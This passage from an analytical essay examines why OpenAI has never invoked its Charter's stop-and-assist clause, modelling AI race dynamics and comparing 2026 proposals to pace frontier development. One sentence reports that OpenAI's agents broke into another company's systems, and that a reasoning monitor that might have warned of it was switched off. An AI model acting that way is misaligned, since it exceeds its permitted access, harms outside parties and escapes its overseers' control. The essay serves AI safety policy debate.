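For most of the clause's existence, OpenAI had no reason to invoke it. Hardly anyone in 2019 or 2021, for example, thought a rival was within two years of AGI. Only a short period needs any further explanation.

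When Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during this president's term, the term had nearly four years left. If "probably" meant just over half, and the chance was the same in every month, he was giving the whole field about a 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. That is well below the Charter's example trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If he still thinks AGI will probably arrive before the term ends in January 2029, the two-year chance in December 2026 is about 48 per cent. No single rival can have a better chance than the whole field, so even now this forecast would not meet the example trigger. The blogger who argued in March 2026 that the trigger had been met relied on a shorter forecast from Altman, of roughly two years. Brockman's "AGI era" remark in September implies an even shorter one.

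OpenAI's silence is the main evidence against this explanation. If OpenAI had checked and found that nobody qualified, it could have said so. It might have held back because saying that Anthropic isn't "value-aligned" would start a quarrel, and saying that Anthropic isn't close to AGI would commit OpenAI to a standard that a rival might meet a year later. But OpenAI also hasn't described how it checks, which it could do without naming anyone.

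#### Nobody's job

OpenAI has published no finding on whether any rival qualifies. That silence fits better with the fact that the clause names no one to decide, so nobody has to produce a finding. By contrast, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the specific job of overseeing model releases, and the committee's chair says it has delayed some of them.

A company can also misjudge a rival's models, since it can misjudge its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI already had a tool that could have given warning by monitoring the models' reasoning, but it hadn't switched the tool on because it had underestimated the models, according to 凤凰网.

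Still, this can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's managers must follow Anthropic and Google closely for commercial reasons, and they could easily put one person in charge of the question. After repeated public requests, the lack of a designated judge looks more like reluctance than an oversight.

#### The cost

Insiders have a lot to lose if OpenAI steps aside. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He left in 2024 and no longer has a vote, but his stake shows what a founder's shares can be worth. The amount of money at stake in honouring the promise has also grown each time investors have valued OpenAI more highly.

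Financial loss may not be the only deterrent to invoking the clause, or even the main one. Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't worried about losing his equity on the weekend of the merger talks, but that he didn't want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. People who have spent years building a company would probably resist merging it with a rival even without $7 billion at stake.

OpenAI does make some sacrifices for safety. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused the training of stronger models after the break-in, and it later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions set back work on a product by weeks or months, though, while following the clause could mean losing the business. They are consistent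 with a company that will make limited sacrifices for safety but won't step aside for a rival.

How much OpenAI would lose by honoring the clause is a good reason to predict that it will refuse when a rival qualifies, but it explains less about why the clause hasn't been invoked so far. No rival has clearly qualified, and if none has, OpenAI hasn't yet refused to honor the clause.

#### Distrust

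OpenAI and Anthropic have been bitter rivals almost since Anthropic's founding. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry. Much of the ill feeling is personal. According to the New Yorker, Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

The merger talks support this view of the quarrel. The two companies are only known to have discussed merging during the few days when Altman was out, and Amodei would have replaced him. Anthropic's leaders were apparently willing to join OpenAI, but not under Altman. One episode can't prove much, particularly as people at OpenAI would have considered unusual ideas during the crisis anyway.

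Distrust hasn't prevented smaller forms of cooperation, such as the safety work with Google that Claims Journal reported in September. But OpenAI's leaders can share test results with a competitor they dislike, whereas honouring the clause would require them to trust that competitor with AGI.

OpenAI's directors could find reasons for doubt inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. If some of Anthropic's safety researchers think this, an OpenAI director could sincerely conclude that the company isn't "safety-conscious" enough. But the director would also have to explain why OpenAI should continue, since Coxon criticised both companies equally.

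#### A change of mind

OpenAI's leaders could have stopped worrying about a late race, or stopped believing that standing aside is the right remedy for one.

OpenAI's leaders still seem worried. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes. Some evidence points the other way, since an OpenAI representative replied "that's not, like, a thing" when New Yorker reporters asked to meet researchers working on "existential safety". In a post that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI employee answered that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and had some of the most computing power. The representative may not have known the phrase. Pachocki's considered statement is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think than an awkward reply to a journalist.

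OpenAI's leaders appear to have dropped the commitment to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and assist it. Altman left it out of the April 2026 principles, and a news comparison on index.vn called the result a "180-degree shift" on competition. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", while OpenAI also proposed limits on how capable AI should become. Together, these amount to a plan for everyone to keep building under shared rules. The main evidence against a change of mind is that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, but California requires OpenAI to publish it, so this is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

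#### How they fit together

Until about 2025, OpenAI did not act on the clause because its conditions had not been met. After that, the best explanation is that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about the clause's remedy for a race, which would explain why they keep warning about a race but never mention the clause. They could have done this without telling anyone because no one was appointed to judge whether the conditions were met. Cost was probably a major reason too, though no published document shows the leaders weighing the clause against their shares.

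Internal documents could help show why OpenAI has never invoked the clause. A dated review that compared OpenAI with its rivals and found that none qualified would be strong evidence that the company had taken the conditions seriously. A message from a director calling the clause obsolete would point to a change of mind. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's internal documents public, and neither a review nor a message of this kind seems to be among them. But his lawyers were looking for evidence about profit and control, so they had little reason to search for either.

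### The case for staying in the race

OpenAI could also argue that it has been right not to invoke the clause. Several labs are at a similar stage, and which one looks strongest can change within months. If OpenAI stopped competing with one of them and helped it instead, the others would keep competing.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are level and Google is three months behind. If OpenAI withdraws, Anthropic can spend about three months on extra testing before Google catches up, plus any time gained from OpenAI's help. If Google is only two weeks behind, OpenAI has given up its own AGI work to give Anthropic two more weeks. If all three are level, OpenAI's withdrawal alone gives Anthropic no extra time. OpenAI would also lose its influence over other labs and governments, which would have less reason to listen to a company that had left the frontier.

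This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's leaders could believe it without being greedy. Axios reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Someone who holds that view would expect one company's exit to achieve little.

Critics can reply that the clause was written to prevent exactly this kind of race, in which several labs are within months of each other and none has much time for safety. If a close contest is a reason not to invoke the clause, OpenAI would have to wait until one rival was comfortably ahead. But that rival would already have time for testing and would hardly need OpenAI to stop, so the promise would apply mainly when it was least useful.

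The critics are right about the purpose of the clause, and their reply should trouble anyone at OpenAI who thinks a tight race is an excuse for not invoking it. But they haven't shown that standing aside would work with a third lab close behind. OpenAI wrote the clause as if there would be only one rival, and in 2018 it perhaps had only Google's DeepMind in mind. With three or more serious contenders, one company's withdrawal may do very little unless the others slow down too.

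OpenAI therefore has a respectable reason not to stop competing today, but no comparable reason for failing to prepare. The gaps between labs could widen within a year, and if a careful rival pulled ahead while another lab was still close enough to pressure it to rush, OpenAI would need to know quickly whether the clause applied. A few people could start working on that now without slowing OpenAI's research.

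## Whether such a pledge would slow a race, and what has been proposed instead

OpenAI's best excuse for staying in the race is that a third lab may be close behind. The strength of that excuse depends on how much each lab minds losing and which labs would still be racing after OpenAI stopped.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

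A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward other teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The stop-and-assist clause amounts to a promise of low enmity towards a qualifying rival. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams could lower enmity by sharing technology or merging into joint projects, which is close to what OpenAI promised five years later.

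The effect of enmity, e, is clearest when every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level of s − Δ or lower. That would give the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of being safe if e is 1 and a 40 per cent chance if e is 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

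This calculation uses the runner-up's enmity, so a lab in second place can make the leader safer by minding less about losing. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the clause, but it is weaker if there is a third lab. The original model gives every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works if they differ. Suppose OpenAI trails the leader by 0.2, a third lab trails the leader by 0.3, and both have an enmity of 1. If OpenAI's enmity drops to zero, the leader's safety rises only from 20 to 30 per cent, because the leader still has to stay ahead of the third lab. If the third lab is level with OpenAI, the leader's safety doesn't rise at all.

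The model also implies that information can make a race more dangerous, which is a problem for the clause because OpenAI can't apply it without learning how close its rivals are to AGI. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, where capability and safety matter equally, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and 67 per cent if both know everything. With an enmity of 0.5, the figures are zero and 42 per cent. If the labs share information about their progress while they still badly want to beat each other, they could make the race more dangerous.

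### Racing or assisting

In a simplified example with invented numbers, OpenAI and a qualifying rival are equally close to AGI. If they race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If OpenAI assists the rival, the rival is certain to win and has time for testing, so the chance of a safe outcome rises to 90 per cent.

Racing is then worth 0.6(1 − 0.5e) to OpenAI, because the rival would build AGI in half of the safe outcomes. Assisting is worth 0.9(1 − e). The two are equal when e is 0.5, and assisting is better below that. At an enmity of 0.8, racing is worth 0.36 and assisting 0.18, so OpenAI would race and accept a 40 per cent chance of disaster instead of 10 per cent. Most people outside the two companies presumably care far more about whether AGI is safe than about which company builds it, so they would want OpenAI to assist.

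With a third lab added, each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning if all three race. Racing is then worth 0.6(1 − ⅔e) to OpenAI if it minds losing to either competitor equally. The value of assisting depends on how much the third lab still hurries the rival.

| Labs in the race | Chance of a safe outcome if OpenAI assists | Assisting is better if e is below | OpenAI's gain from assisting at e = 0.2 |
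|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Three | 90% | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Three | 80% | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Three | 70% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Three | 60% | Never | −0.04 |

The third lab's presence slightly strengthens the case for assisting if the rival can still take its time, because OpenAI would probably have lost anyway and has less to give up. The gain shrinks only because the third lab puts pressure on the rival. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar objection to pauses by the leading labs. He thinks labs need a lead to afford costly precautions, and that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

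A careless third lab makes the assistance more important. Suppose OpenAI's enmity is 0.2 towards the rival and 0.8 towards the third lab, and OpenAI's withdrawal raises the chance of a safe outcome from 60 to 70 per cent. OpenAI's payoff from racing is 0.40. If it only stops, leaving the other two labs with equal chances of winning, its payoff falls to 0.35. If it also helps the rival, raising the rival's chance of winning to two-thirds, its payoff is 0.42. OpenAI was right to promise both to stop and to assist, because stopping without assisting could be worse than racing.

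The 90 per cent figure may be too generous. Axios quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". If extra testing time raised the chance of safety from 60 to just 65 per cent, assisting in the two-lab race would be better for OpenAI only if its enmity were below about 0.14. A lab that stands aside therefore needs some reason to think that the winner will know how to use the extra time to improve safety.

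### How a pledge would change the labs' behaviour

A year after the Charter, OpenAI's own researchers cited the clause in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) as a step a company might take to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They identified five things that make labs more likely to cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a lab that is careful while others are not, a small gain for a lab that cuts corners while others are careful, and a large shared loss if every lab cuts corners.

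They express this as an inequality, in which a lab should be careful if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Here p is the chance that the other lab will be careful too, and the payoffs are a if both are careful, b if only this lab is, c if only the other lab is, and d if neither is. With invented payoffs of 10, 2, 9 and 4, a lab should be careful only if p is above two-thirds. If OpenAI credibly promises to stop competing with and assist a rival close to AGI, a careful rival has less to lose from going slowly, which raises the rival's b. Raising b from 2 to 3.5 lowers the threshold to one-third, so the rival needs much less trust in OpenAI's precautions.

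Such a pledge works only if the rival believes it. Askell and her co-authors point out that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, because a company that visibly trusts another less should expect to be trusted less in return. By leaving the clause out of its April 2026 principles, OpenAI may have made its rivals more suspicious than if it had never promised anything.

Their paper also raises the possibility that the race would continue after one lab built AGI. In that case, the winner would still have to stay ahead, so OpenAI would relieve the pressure only for as long as it stayed out. The clause also asks for much more than what they call "cooperation", which means that labs keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete on research.

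#### Rewarding the appearance of safety

Rivals that want OpenAI's help would have a reason to look careful, which could do some good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters. Labs would be much more tempted to pretend if doing so could win them the use of OpenAI's computers. An assessor would therefore have to judge a lab mainly by what it had given up for safety.

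#### Encouraging the leader to speed up

The clause also rewards a lab for being close to AGI. A rival with a 45 per cent chance of success within two years could skip some testing to get above 50 per cent and qualify for help. OpenAI has a similar incentive, because it owes no one assistance as long as it stays ahead.

A lab can believe it is speeding up for the sake of safety. In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander defended a plan in which careful labs build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. He was arguing against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), which calls on worried labs and employees to stop now. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as openly racing to dominate, since both sides think they are the good guys and need to get ahead. Amodei rejects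 this description of Anthropic's "race to the top", which he says means setting an example. But he accepts that setting an example works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field.

A believable clause could reduce this incentive, because a careful lab wouldn't need to outpace OpenAI if it expected OpenAI to stop competing. But the clause would have to reward time spent on safety as well as closeness to AGI. As written, it doesn't ensure that the rival slows down.

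#### Conditional promises

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Scott Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, one among the companies most concerned with alignment. The stop-and-assist clause is a one-sided version of his second choice, since only the company that made the pledge stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but he finds the practical difference between the two camps smaller than it looks.

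Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a middle option in which one lab stops its capabilities research on terms that suit its own organisation, moves people to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't pause in response. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to agree to conditional pauses than to pause outright, because conditional pauses would require them to act on ambiguous, strategic evidence, which they rarely do. This seems a very good criticism of OpenAI's clause, which was easy to promise in 2018, when the situation was distant, but would require OpenAI to act on a disputed forecast about a competitor.

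### The proposals of 2026

#### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem, in which any lab would lose too much by slowing down alone.

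The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted when he endorsed their request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Notebookcheck, they worried mainly about AI automating AI research and wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify. Fortune (2026) found their language careful and slightly vague. That probably helped them get so many signatures, but it postponed the hard choices. Four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what "pacing" meant or how it would work.

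#### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September: evaluators inside each lab, coordination among democratic countries' labs, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment.

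On 30 November he outlined legislation that would require companies to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing. The government could block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

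Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they show that a long pause in one part of a lab's work can have little effect if its other research continues.

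Lifland supports much of the plan but considers it far too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

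Others object more to Amodei's role than to his numbers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* added that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving the government power to block models. Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

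#### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman adopt Pachocki's measure, perplexity, though the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

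Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), a writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a lab that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold, though this requirement has no effect until somebody sets one.

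#### How they compare with the clause

| | Stop-and-assist clause | Employees' letter | Amodei's November plan | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful, value-aligned rival is close to AGI first | None set; the worry is automated AI research | A much stronger model, or an unacceptable risk | AI reaches an agreed level relative to people |
| Judge | Nobody named | Nobody named | A government agency, with outside testers | Nobody named |
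| Duties | OpenAI stops competing and assists | Governments develop tools for a slowdown | Labs assess risks, admit evaluators and wait | Labs show that their safeguards are good enough |
| Reciprocity | None | Companies and countries slow together | The law binds all frontier labs | Every frontier lab accepts the limits |
| Enforcement | Weak and indirect | Verification, but no stated penalty | Government power to block models | Not stated |

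All three newer proposals would apply the same restraint to every lab, including the third lab that could undermine OpenAI's withdrawal, so nobody would have to decide which lab deserves to win. The triggers in Amodei's plan and OpenAI's limits depend on what a lab's own models can do, which the lab can test directly, while the clause requires a forecast about another lab's models. But the proposals leave every lab in the race, so the leader would not gain a competitor's computers and staff for safety work, and would still have to worry about that competitor overtaking it.

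Amodei's proposal is the most complete of the three because it names a judge and gives that judge real power. But it depends on Congress, and any joint slowdown the labs arrange without government help carries antitrust risk. OpenAI could improve its own clause much sooner.

### What a redrafted clause would need

A better version might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

> Twice a year, and whenever a leading lab reports that AI does most of its research, a standing independent panel will compare OpenAI with its rivals. If the panel finds that a rival is clearly more likely to build AGI first, is at least as careful as OpenAI, and would gain at least three months for safety work, OpenAI will end frontier training within 30 days and offer the rival computers and safety staff. In return, the rival must limit its spending on capabilities and let the panel check that it does.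 If the labs are too close together in the race for this to help, OpenAI will offer all of them a joint slowdown on equal terms. OpenAI may resume training if the rival breaks its promises.

The regular reviews address Irving's objection as far as any wording can. The panel would have to reach a finding by a fixed date, so OpenAI's leaders could not use ambiguous evidence as a reason to delay. Automated AI research would start an extra review but would not trigger the duties, since a lab could automate its research and still be some way from AGI.

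The three-month test is needed because a third lab may be close behind the rival. Suppose the rival is one month ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of Google. OpenAI's withdrawal would increase the rival's lead over its nearest competitor from one month to five, a gain of four months, which meets the test. If Google is only two months behind the rival, the gain is one month, and OpenAI should propose a joint slowdown instead. That would probably need government approval, which OpenAI should seek well before any review finds that the labs are close.

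The limit on the rival's spending, taken from the sample agreement, also gives the rival less reason to speed up its work to get OpenAI's help. The panel could relax the limit if a careless lab were close behind.

OpenAI would also have to put the clause in a document that binds its directors, such as its certificate of incorporation, and give an outsider power to enforce it. Askell and her co-authors note that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. OpenAI could give the attorneys general a similar role by adding the clause to its restructuring agreements.

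Other labs could adopt the same text, and the requirement that the rival be clearly more likely to finish first would keep two labs from having to stop for each other. But a clause adopted only by American labs would not restrain a Chinese lab close behind them. The panel would have to include that lab in its three-month test, and if the lab was close enough to fail the test, only governments could arrange the slowdown.
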